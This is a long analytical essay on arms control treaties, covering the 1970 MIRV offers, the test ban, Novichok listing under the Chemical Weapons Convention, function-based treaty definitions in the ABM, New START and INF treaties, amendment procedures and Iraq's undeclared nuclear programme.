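At Vienna in April 1970 each government offered a MIRV ban with different terms.

| Offer | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
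|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet Union | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each country wanted to keep the activity that suited it. Under the American terms, the United States, which was close to finishing its tests, could have kept making and storing MIRVs, ready for a breakout. The Soviet Union had not begun testing and could never have developed a reliable MIRV under those terms. Under the Soviet terms, Moscow could have caught up in testing, and the Americans would have had to trust it not to manufacture what it had tested. In his memoirs, Smith called this an "ingenious and disingenuous MIRV mismatch" and remarked that cynics might suspect the two sides of secretly cooperating.

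The American demand for inspections was probably not sincere. Kieninger concludes that Nixon wanted an offer that would satisfy Congress but that Moscow would reject, and that Kissinger added inspections to ensure the rejection. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, gave much the same account in his memoirs. Kissinger wrote that the offer would give the government "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". The conditions went well beyond looking inside missiles and included inspections of anti-aircraft missile sites and the dismantling of early warning radars.

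The delegation tried to make the offer more acceptable. A speaker who was apparently one of its members told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the delegation had asked Washington for permission to add a ban on production. It did not ask to drop the demand for inspections. Washington refused, and the speaker thought the offer was plainly unacceptable to the Soviet side without this addition. McCloy complained to Nixon in June that the government was open to the criticism that its proposal had not been reasonable. He doubted that anyone could negotiate a MIRV ban later if it was separated from the rest of the package.

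### The case for keeping MIRVs

Laird defended the decision in a 1985 essay, which Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) quotes at length. He wrote that MIRVs were a fairly cheap way to modernise American missiles when many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending. He also argued that they would allow more warheads to survive a Soviet first strike and were a precaution against Soviet missile defences. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the negotiations, and that MIRVs were the American counterweight.

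This is a serious argument, and the part about Soviet missile production was true. But Laird and Kissinger were saying that they had weighed the danger of Soviet MIRVs and preferred to have American ones, so their argument does not support the view that technology caught the negotiators off guard. The point about missile defences also became much weaker in 1972, when the ABM Treaty, the other half of SALT I, limited each country to two defended sites. Two years later Schlesinger told a Senate committee that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defences, although it had by then been deploying them for almost four years.

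In the article, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon says verification had some influence but was not decisive. He thinks the main causes were the Soviet build-up and an American wish to be able to attack Soviet missiles and other military targets.

William Hyland, who served on Kissinger's staff, agreed that the refusal to ban MIRVs was "the key decision in the entire history of SALT I" and that it harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have done better. They would have had to force the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then persuade the Soviet Union to agree.

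Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a ban on flight tests. The speaker in the WGBH interview said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have agreed to one, even though it would have left the Americans ahead. This account is second-hand and was given after the event, and the offer Moscow made in 1970 allowed tests. Hyland may well have been right. But the American government never made an offer that would have tested Soviet interest, and Nixon forbade Smith to present his plan for a general freeze, which would have included MIRVs. In October 1969, before the exploratory talks opened, Nixon had told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

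### The price of a zero-yield treaty

Simulation can hardly have surprised the people who negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because the United States made stockpile stewardship a condition of its support. On 11 August 1995 President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on tests of any yield, and attached six safeguards. The first was the stewardship programme. Others required the country to keep modern weapons laboratories and the ability to resume tests. Under the last, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify a type of warhead critical to deterrence.

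In effect this was a bargain within the American government. Some officials in the Pentagon and the laboratories had wanted to keep the right to conduct very small tests. They gave that up, and in return the laboratories received a large research programme. Clinton also needed the Senate to approve the treaty.

India objected to this arrangement while the treaty was still a draft. Its diplomats argued that a ban on explosions alone would let countries with advanced laboratories keep improving their weapons, while everyone else had to stop. They wanted a broader ban and a commitment from the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date. In June 1996 the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India would not sign. In August India blocked the consensus that the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, needed to adopt the text. The treaty's supporters took it to the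 United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3.

India had its own interests. It had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, wanted to keep the option of building weapons, and tested again in May 1998. The draft also required India to ratify before the treaty could take effect, which India resented as pressure. But India's description of the gap was largely accurate, at least for modified warheads, and the nuclear powers heard it before they signed.

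Governments were willing to ban very small explosions that the monitoring network cannot detect, so the difficulty of detecting simulations doesn't by itself explain why the treaty permits them. Governments could also have closed the test sites. That would have ended the subcritical experiments there and been easier to check than a limit on computing, but the United States wanted those experiments for stewardship.

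### What governments knew about Novichok agents

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention expected chemists to invent new poisons, and wrote the general purpose criterion to cover them. It is less clear what they could have known about the Novichok family. In 1992, the year they finished the text, Vil Mirzayanov lost his job at the Soviet institute where he had worked for almost three decades. Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’* (2018) reports that he and another scientist then described the Novichok programme in a newspaper article.

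Russia prosecuted him for revealing secret information, as the Russian investigative outlet Proekt recounts. This made his story more believable, since a government has little reason to prosecute someone for disclosing a weapon that does not exist. In the NZ Herald, a reporter who covered the case recalled General Anatoly Kuntsevich, President Yeltsin's adviser on chemical disarmament, telling him, "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules." The government maintained that it had never given up defensive research and was not stockpiling Novichok, so it had no duty to report the agent. That position is hard to reconcile with Russia's later denials that it had ever researched such agents.

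More material appeared over the next fifteen years. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites a chapter by Mirzayanov in an American report of October 1995 and a US Defense Department report of January 2001. The chemical formulas came later. According to the Russian Defence Ministry, as reported by the state news agency TASS, an American handbook printed formulas in 2007 and Mirzayanov published six in his book in 2008. The Russian government has an interest in showing that anyone could get the recipe, but Kelle also lists reference books from those years that printed chemical structures.

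Kelle found that these publications contradicted one another. Some structures matched compounds in Soviet chemistry papers and patents from the late 1960s and early 1970s, but those sources said little about uses beyond a few mentions of pesticides. Many of the other structures had no experimental data behind them. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, considered the subject in 2011 while preparing a review of new science for the members' conference in 2013. It had no information that could confirm the structures or link them to the Soviet programme, and little had changed when the Director-General asked for its advice in 2018.

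The board had good scientific reasons to be cautious, but governments that knew more did not help. On 3 April 2009 the US State Department sent a cable, later leaked, to its delegation to the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. *Australia Group* (2009) told the delegates to avoid any substantive discussion of Mirzayanov's book or of "Fourth Generation Agents", another name for Novichoks. If anyone raised the book, the delegates were to report it, claim to be unfamiliar with the issue and quietly suggest leaving it to "experts in capitals". The cable also encouraged other members to raise problems during a systematic review of the group's control lists.

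The cable gives no reason for this. American officials may not have wanted to confirm that the formulas were right, since that would have helped anyone trying to make the agents. They may have wanted to protect intelligence sources, or to avoid a quarrel with Russia, which was then destroying its declared chemical weapons. The phrase about experts in capitals may mean that governments were discussing the matter in secret. These are all guesses, and the cable shows only one government's policy at one meeting.

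Still, the cable counts against the idea that governments would have listed the agents if they had been able to. After the Salisbury attack made the subject unavoidable, three governments drafted a proposal covering two whole families in about seven months. They had a confirmed sample, which nobody had offered the advisers in 2011, but laboratories could have made related chemicals without waiting for an attack. In 2016, scientists at one of the OPCW's designated laboratories published measurements of one, which they had made in a tiny quantity.

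Russia's part in the gap was a choice of a different kind. Any state that had kept working on these agents as weapons had a strong reason to want them left off the list. CBRNe World's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), based on an interview with Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, presents Russia's disregard for the Convention as a deliberate pattern. Better forecasting by the drafters would not have changed Russia's behavior.

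### Why inspections are hard to accept

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that monitoring limits decided what the treaties could count. Spiers thought inspections of deployed warheads were not negotiable, and START limited warheads only once the Soviet Union had agreed to inspections. Coe and Vaynman make the best-developed argument of this kind in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They think that sufficiently intrusive inspection could verify almost any limit, but that inspectors would also learn things about a country's defences that could help an enemy attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being inspected.

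They express this in a model in which one state may arm in secret and another watches it. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, at which point the other side would notice, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit the two states gain from the deal. W is what the cheating state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of arming. The factor δ, which is less than one, gives future gains less weight than present ones. The left side is the benefit a cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

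Suppose that secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success in each round. If the other side detects 20 percent of unsuccessful attempts, a cheater has a 28 percent chance of losing the benefits of the deal. If it detects 80 percent, the chance rises to 82 percent. Satellites can improve detection this much without anyone's permission. Inspections can also improve it this much, but they may weaken the inspected state's position in a war, and a state will refuse inspections that weaken it too much.

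The Washington and London naval treaties between the world wars fit the theory well. They limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could easily see them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, because civilian factories and trained reservists could switch to military use and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to see what he called the "bareness of the cupboard".

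The problem was worse for Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff in the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that he was still hiding something.

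Negotiators can sometimes design a way around the problem. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides eventually agreed on a narrower system. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

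Coe and Vaynman argue that improved satellites allowed SALT I to succeed where a similar American proposal of 1964 had failed. Better satellites largely explain why the Interim Agreement counted launchers, but not why there was no ban on MIRV flight tests, which American sensors could have monitored without inspectors. In 1970 the American government asked for inspections that its own advisers considered unnecessary, expecting Moscow to refuse. The conflict between transparency and security was real, and Nixon and Kissinger used it to avoid an agreement they did not want.

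Coe and Vaynman argue against explanations based on a desire for superiority, because even a government that wants to stay ahead should prefer to do it cheaply through an agreement. Kissinger tried roughly that in May 1973, when he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on its land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. That August, Kissinger admitted privately that the American position on MIRVs was so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. An agreement that preserves one side's lead needs the other side's consent, and the Soviet Union expected to do better by catching up. Vaynman's later book examines how domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

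The theory also helps explain the other two treaties, though Coe and Vaynman do not apply it to them in this way. To establish what every toxic chemical was for, an inspector would have to read a company's research files, including its trade secrets, whereas a schedule limits most of the questions to named substances. A ban on simulating nuclear explosions would be even harder to inspect, because foreign inspectors would have to see the programs and test data used to design warheads, which nuclear powers want to keep secret from both their rivals and countries without nuclear weapons.

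## Treaty wording meant to cover future weapons

An item-based treaty definition names particular objects, such as the launchers of SALT I or the chemicals on a schedule, and usually misses weapons developed later. A function-based definition describes what a weapon does, so it can cover one that hasn't been invented yet. The general purpose criterion is similar but depends on the owner's intent. The ABM Treaty, New START and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty all relied partly on function-based wording, and governments argued over what each one covered.

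Item-based wording can be just as unclear if the parties have not agreed how to measure the items it names. SALT I prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the documents in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* show that the two sides never agreed on what made a missile heavy. This led to the dispute over the SS-19.

### What the ABM Treaty defined

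The main purpose of the ABM Treaty of 1972 was to stop either side from defending its whole territory, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be readier to strike first. The treaty let each country keep two missile defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a later protocol cut this to one site. The parties checked compliance only by national technical means (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

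Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM system by its function, as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III prohibited deploying ABM systems except at the permitted sites. In Article V, each party promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*.

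The negotiators also attached Agreed Statement D, a clause about future technology. It covered ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, that included "components capable of substituting for" the three existing ones. According to a summary by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, if either country created such a system, the two would discuss specific limits on it in the Standing Consultative Commission. Any limits they agreed on would become amendments to the treaty.

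### The dispute over lasers in space

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its scientists studied lasers and particle beams that might destroy missiles from orbit, but testing them in space appeared to violate Article V of the ABM Treaty. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty, prepared by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. This became known as the broad reading because it gave the United States and the Soviet Union more freedom, and the established interpretation, under which the treaty prohibited more, became known as the narrow reading.

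Supporters of the broad reading took the three components in Article II's definition as a complete list, so that "ABM system" meant only the technology of 1972. They also argued that Agreed Statement D would have been redundant if the articles already covered lasers. They concluded that Article V did not apply to lasers and that Agreed Statement D, which did, only called for talks about limits before anyone deployed one. Sofaer added that, according to the classified negotiating record, Soviet negotiators had resisted American attempts to ban future systems. He argued that the Soviet Union had therefore never accepted such a ban and that the United States was not bound by one either. On this reading, both countries could develop and test a laser weapon in orbit.

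Defenders of the narrow reading replied that the word "currently" showed that the list described ABM systems in 1972, while the function defined them. They also argued that Agreed Statement D was not redundant. Everyone agreed that the treaty allowed work on fixed, land-based lasers, because Article V prohibited only the other kinds of basing, so the parties had to specify what would happen if such a laser worked. Agreed Statement D did this by ruling out deployment until they had amended the treaty. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record in 1987 and concluded that it did not support Sofaer. Among the American delegates, Gerard Smith, who had led them, rejected the broad reading, while Paul Nitze came to support it.

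The narrow reading fits the text better. Agreed Statement D uses the term "ABM systems" for the future devices, which makes little sense if the term covers only interceptors, launchers and radars. The broad reading would also, oddly, ban a test of an interceptor missile in orbit but allow a test of a laser designed to do the same job. But the drafters had made much of the treaty's coverage of future weapons depend on the word "currently", and 13 years later a government with a strong reason to read it differently was able to do so.

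The Reagan administration insisted that the broad reading was legally correct but said it would keep its programme within the narrow one. From 1987 Congress restricted money for tests that the narrow reading prohibited, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### What monitors could check under the ABM Treaty

The treaty's limits on 1972 technology were specific enough for monitors to check. NTI notes that it specified the number and characteristics of permitted radars in detail and allowed each country no more than 15 launchers at its test ranges. The treaty set no comparable figures for lasers. Whether a device was "capable of substituting for" an interceptor depended on its performance, which a satellite photograph would not show. A mirror and a telescope in orbit might be part of a weapon or only track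 missiles for early warning.

Smith had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a device left the laboratory for field testing. One reason he gave was that national technical means could not reliably observe laboratory work. So even on the narrow reading, a country could lawfully do much of the work on a space weapon before the other side had any chance of seeing it.

The treaty's functional definition also eventually needed numerical limits. It covered defences against "strategic" missiles but did not define the boundary between these and shorter-range missiles. By the 1990s the United States was building faster interceptors against shorter-range missiles, and Russia feared that they might also work against its long-range force. In 1997 the two sides agreed to allow such defences if they were tested only against targets slower than five kilometres per second and with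 ranges under 3,500 kilometres. Monitors can measure speed and range in a flight test, but the agreement never entered into force.

### New types and new kinds under New START

New START defined intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, but not "strategic offensive arms", the term in its full title. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the State Department prepared for the Senate, explains how the treaty distinguished two categories of future weapons. A "new type" was a new model that met one of the treaty's definitions, and the treaty covered it automatically. A "new kind" was an offensive weapon of strategic range that met none of them.

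Article V provided very little for new kinds of weapons. A party that believed one was emerging had "the right to raise the question" in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body. The State Department's analysis says the clause was only for emphasis, because either party could already put anything on the agenda. If the two disagreed, the country deploying the weapon had to try to resolve the matter, but it did not have to delay deployment while it did so.

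The United States had its own reasons for keeping the clause weak, as it was considering long-range weapons without nuclear warheads. During the negotiations, it stated that it would not regard future weapons of this type as new kinds if they fell outside the existing definitions.

The clause faced its first serious test in March 2018, when President Putin publicly presented several new strategic weapons. *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems* (Melamed and Rusten, 2019) compared six Russian systems with the treaty's definitions.

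| System | What it is | Position under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Covered as a new type |
| Avangard | Hypersonic glider launched by an intercontinental missile | Covered through the missile that carries it |
| Kinzhal | Missile launched from a MiG-31 aircraft | Not covered, because the aircraft's range is too short |
| Tsirkon | Hypersonic cruise missile with a range of about 500 km | Not covered, and not the sort of weapon the treaty was for |
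| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo of strategic range | Not covered, but a candidate new kind |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile of strategic range | Not covered, but a candidate new kind |

Avangard was the most technically novel weapon that came under the treaty. It separates from its rocket, then glides and manoeuvres through the atmosphere, whereas an ordinary warhead falls along a predictable path. The treaty never mentioned gliders, but it counted reentry vehicles, which it defined by function as the part of a missile that survives reentry and delivers a weapon. Pranay Vaddi, who had served on the American delegation to the joint commission, argued in *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START* (2019) that Avangard fitted this definition.

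Russia could have argued that the glider fell outside the treaty, which defined a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path for most of its flight. Instead, it apparently chose to treat the glider and its missile as a variant of the existing SS-19. *Russia Shows Avangard Hypersonic Weapon to United States* (Dahlgren, 2019) reports that Russian officials displayed the glider to Americans on 24–26 November 2019, saying they wanted to keep the treaty "viable and effective". The glider went on duty that December, at least two years before the earliest date that Melamed and Rusten had cited. The function-based definition therefore covered the weapon in time, although experts had misjudged when it would arrive. The Russian government's wish to extend the treaty also helped.

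### Kinzhal and the unused clause

The Kinzhal missile shows how an old treaty definition can treat similarly dangerous weapons differently. A bomber counted as heavy if it could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling, or if it was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Kinzhal follows a ballistic path, so it is not a cruise missile, and carrying it did not make an aircraft a heavy bomber. There was little objection while the carrier was the MiG-31, whose range Vaddi puts at about 1,250 kilometres. The harder case was the Backfire, a medium bomber that Russia was modernising and might have armed with Kinzhal.

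American officials told the Senate in 2010 that a new kind of weapon had to be nuclear-armed, have strategic range and fall outside the treaty's other categories. Vaddi applied this test to the Backfire bomber carrying the Kinzhal missile. He added Kinzhal's range of up to 3,000 kilometres to the Backfire's range of nearly 7,000, which put the total well above the 8,000-kilometre threshold. But Melamed and Rusten expected Kinzhal to fly no more than 600 kilometres, which would make the total at most 7,600, below the threshold. Adding the two ranges was also an interpretation, because the treaty's definition of a heavy bomber used only the range of the aircraft.

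Vaddi accepted that both countries would still have to agree that the Backfire bomber and Kinzhal missile together were a new kind of weapon. They would then have to work out how to inspect it, including at Backfire airfields that Russia had never opened to inspectors. He expected this to require American concessions. In the meantime, he wanted Washington to declare that it would count the Backfire as a heavy bomber if Russia tested Kinzhal on it. The United States had made a similar unilateral statement about missile volume in 1972, and the Soviet Union ignored it.

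The first part of the test, whether a weapon is nuclear-armed, was also hard to verify. Putin said Kinzhal could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, has said he knows of no good answer to the problem of missiles whose crews can easily swap one for the other. In *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition* (2025), he says arms control experts have largely ignored the problem.

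The United States was slow to use the clause. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said in September 2018 that the United States had not yet raised the Russian weapons in the joint commission. The Congressional Research Service also reports that Russian officials said some of them did not meet the treaty's definitions. The following May, Thompson (2019) complained to the Senate about Cold War treaties that cover "limited types of nuclear weapons", and she and a Pentagon colleague warned that Russia's new kinds of weapons would not count under New START. That was true of Poseidon and Burevestnik. Raising the weapons in the commission would have had little downside, but Russia could have continued with them anyway.

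The gap did limited harm while the treaty lasted, because the weapons outside it were not ready. *Signal and Substance* (2026), an assessment by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, says Poseidon and Burevestnik were still subject to repeated test failures and unverified claims nearly eight years after Putin presented them. It says much the same of Sarmat, which the treaty did cover, so the treaty's wording does not explain the delays.

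New START expired on 5 February 2026 after fifteen years. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so American inspectors had only about three months when they could have visited a deployed Avangard. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep observing the main limits for a year after expiry, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Nothing has replaced the treaty, so the two countries have lost the commission where either could have raised Poseidon.

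### When a definition covers too much

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the use of aerodynamic lift" over most of its path. The ban applied to cruise missiles that were weapon-delivery vehicles.

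The Senate considered the INF Treaty at the height of the dispute over the ABM Treaty, and senators wanted to know whether the INF ban would apply to missiles carrying lasers or other future weapons. In May 1988 the two governments confirmed in writing that it covered weapons based on current or future technologies. The Senate also attached a condition that the United States would interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval. This would make it harder for a later administration to reinterpret the treaty, as Sofaer had done with the ABM Treaty.

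These precautions kept the definition from being too narrow, but its breadth caused trouble. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia replied with its own accusations, including that American armed drones such as the Predator and the Reaper were ground-launched cruise missiles. A Reaper has no pilot on board, flies on wings under its own power, takes off from the ground, carries weapons and can travel much more than 500 kilometres.

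American officials answered that a missile makes a one-way trip, while a drone returns and can fly again. The definition does not mention this difference, so Russia's argument had some support in the text. The American reading is still more sensible. In ordinary language, an aircraft that lands and refuels is not a missile. The negotiators also wanted to remove weapons that could deliver a nuclear attack on Europe or the Soviet Union with little warning, and a slow drone carrying small anti-tank missiles does not pose that danger. Russia was developing armed drones of its own, which suggests that it wanted a counter-accusation more than it wanted to ban such weapons.

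The United States first fired a missile from a Predator in 2001, long after the negotiators had finished. They could have excluded reusable aircraft from the definition if they had thought that such aircraft might be armed. Even when drafters define weapons by function, and so don't have to predict which dangerous devices will appear, they still have to predict which harmless devices will fit the definition.

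The drones were probably a minor cause of the treaty's collapse in 2019. The main dispute was over Russia's 9M729 missile. Here both sides agreed on the rule, which banned any such missile that could fly 500 kilometres. Russia said this one could fly at most 480, and the United States said it had flown much farther in tests. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary exhibit could not prove the missile's range. Mayhew and colleagues note that the treaty's joint commission failed to resolve either side's accusations. They recommend raising such disputes in such a commission early and in confidence, before governments commit to public positions.

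### Giving inspectors something to measure

A definition is useful to inspectors only when the parties have attached procedures to it. New START specified when each covered weapon began to count. A missile counted once it left the factory, a silo once workers first installed and closed its door, a submarine's launchers once the submarine was launched, and a bomber once its airframe left the assembly building. Each side gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left a factory, which helped the other side's satellites follow it. Vaddi adds that every weapon carried a unique identifier, so inspectors could trace it from production to destruction.

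Poseidon had none of this. If the two countries had declared it a new kind, they would still have had to choose whether to count torpedoes, launch tubes or submarines, and to decide where inspectors could go. A treaty definition that covers a weapon makes it illegal to exceed the limit, which matters to a state that cares about its legal reputation, but it does not help anyone find the weapon.

Ford expects this problem to grow as more military capability moves into software. He argues that the range of a missile or the number of warheads it can carry was fairly easy to observe, while the important features of a cyber weapon may exist only in its code. A treaty could describe the forbidden function in one sentence, but an owner who showed inspectors the code would often destroy its value. Function-based wording can also make treaties less clear, and unclear treaty language already complicates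 judgements about compliance.

Procedures, like definitions, can become outdated. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires "appropriate international consultations" before an activity that could harmfully interfere with another country's. That phrase is general enough to cover almost anything in orbit, but as War on the Rocks describes, consultation only works if operators have time to talk, and automated systems now change a satellite's course in a split second to avoid a collision. New START's clause on new kinds of strategic offensive arms had a similar weakness, since a country could deploy a weapon faster than a commission could agree on what it was.

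The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's 2019 book chapter *Jurisprudential space junk* takes its title from its name for treaties that technology has made obsolete. The image suggests an agreement that stays in force without doing anything useful, like a dead satellite in orbit. SALT I came fairly close to this, as its launcher count held steady while warheads multiplied. The treaties with function-based wording ended differently. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences that the treaty still prohibited, and it left the INF Treaty over a missile that it believed the treaty clearly banned. New START still covered most American and Russian strategic weapons when it expired.

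Three treaties are a small sample, and all three ended for political reasons. But they suggest a drawback of wording meant to cover future weapons that its supporters tend to overlook. A government can build a new weapon and remain a party if the treaty's definition doesn't cover it, but if the definition does, a government that wants the weapon badly enough has to reinterpret the treaty, cheat or leave.

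Some recent proposals rely more on what monitors can see. FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that the United States and Russia keep New START's main limits and check them by satellite, with each side opening silo doors and exposing reentry vehicles at agreed times. This would work for silos, mobile launchers, submarines in port and bombers, but a satellite could not count torpedoes inside a submarine.

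Acton and Vaddi combine the two approaches. They propose that the United States and Russia agree in advance that one future weapon, a long-range nuclear glider launched from the sea, would be a new kind of weapon and count under a follow-on treaty. To make this easier to verify, neither country would put these gliders on ships or submarines that carry certain long-range conventional missiles. The agreement would cover only a weapon somebody had already thought of, but inspectors would know which vessels to visit before the first glider entered service.

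## How regimes are updated, and how long it takes

Drafters cannot foresee every weapon, so most agreements allow for later changes. The main procedures differ in who can start a change, who can stop it and how much of the agreement it can alter. The table's entries for full amendment and technical change describe the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who can block it | What it can change |
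|---|---|---|---|
| Full amendment | Any member, if a third of the members support a conference | Any member that votes no, or a supporter that fails to ratify | Any part of the treaty |
| Simplified technical change | Any member | The members' conference; a lone objector can only delay | Technical and administrative parts of the annexes |
| Standing commission | Either party | Either party | How the parties apply the treaty |
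| Periodic review | Nobody needs to, because the date is fixed | Whoever can block an amendment | Nothing directly |
| Successor treaty | Any government that wants one | Any government whose participation is essential, or its legislature | Everything, including the unit of account |
| Expiry date | Nobody needs to | Any essential party, by refusing a new deal | It ends the old limits without creating new ones |

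### Amending, reviewing and replacing

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes a full amendment very hard. One third of the members, now 65 of 193, must support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none voting against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. That currently means at least 97 ratifications, and each additional supporter is another government that can delay the amendment. A state that abstains does not block the amendment and is bound by it once it takes effect.

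The easier procedure covers technical and administrative provisions in the annexes, including the schedules of chemicals. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting a proposal. If no member objects within the next 90 days, the recommendation stands. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after members are notified, so an uncontested change takes about a year. A single objection sends the decision to the next conference of all members. Russia objected to the main Novichok proposal about five days before the deadline, which delayed the listing by roughly eight months, from around October 2019 to June 2020.

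The drafters excluded some annex provisions from this procedure, notably the rules for challenge inspections. Members can add a chemical fairly quickly, but they need a full amendment to change how inspectors enter a suspected site.

A standing commission suits a two-party treaty because it lets the parties settle details without ratifying anything. Its powers are usually narrow. The ABM Treaty's commission could discuss limits on lasers, but any limits it agreed on would have required amending the treaty. A periodic review lets parties raise a subject without accusing anyone, but it doesn't change the treaty's text. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichok agents in 2011 while preparing for such a review, and the schedules of controlled chemicals stayed as they were.

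A successor treaty can change any part of a regime, but it may also weaken verification. The United States and Russia signed START II in 1993 to reduce deployed warheads further. Mayhew and colleagues recount that ratification problems delayed the treaty and that the two countries abandoned it in 2002. That year they instead concluded SORT, which limited strategic warheads to 1,700 to 2,200. SORT contained no explicit verification provisions, and the parties relied on those of the 1991 START treaty.

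An expiry date gives governments a reason to negotiate but cannot make them agree. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the five-year Interim Agreement in 1972 and started work on SALT II that year, but they didn't finish until 1979, after the Interim Agreement had expired. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) analysed 128 arms control agreements and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. The paper came out of a two-day research event, and the count depends on how they classified each treaty, but the drop is steep. They think such agreements require both sides to trust each other and feel vulnerable at the same time. If they are right, a treaty's expiry date helps only if it falls when both conditions hold.

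Governments facing a veto can also negotiate in a different forum. In 2007 a group of states gave up on consensus about cluster munitions in the existing United Nations forum and began separate talks, with a two-year deadline and decisions by vote. The resulting convention has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, so this approach is a poor way to update an agreement that depends on them, although Wan and colleagues present it as a model.

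### Iraq's undeclared programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards. The fullest account of how they changed is *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010). They explain that the negotiators who designed the system in 1970 and 1971 saw obtaining nuclear material as the main obstacle to building a bomb. Safeguards therefore relied on accounting for material. Each state declared its stocks, and inspectors measured them to make sure none had gone missing.

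Iraq belonged to the treaty and allowed inspections, but inspectors had routine access only to agreed points inside declared facilities. At the Tuwaitha research centre, they checked two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights in Iraq, and they discovered an extensive nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings next to the ones they had been inspecting.

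Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but the rules also let it withhold a lot of information. It declared the uranium concentrate it had imported and did not misuse it. It also produced more than 100 tons of its own, which was not pure enough to be reportable. Iraq did not have to report workshops that made specialised equipment, because they handled no nuclear material, and foreign suppliers did not have to tell the IAEA what they had sold. Iraq could even build a large nuclear plant without telling the IAEA until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

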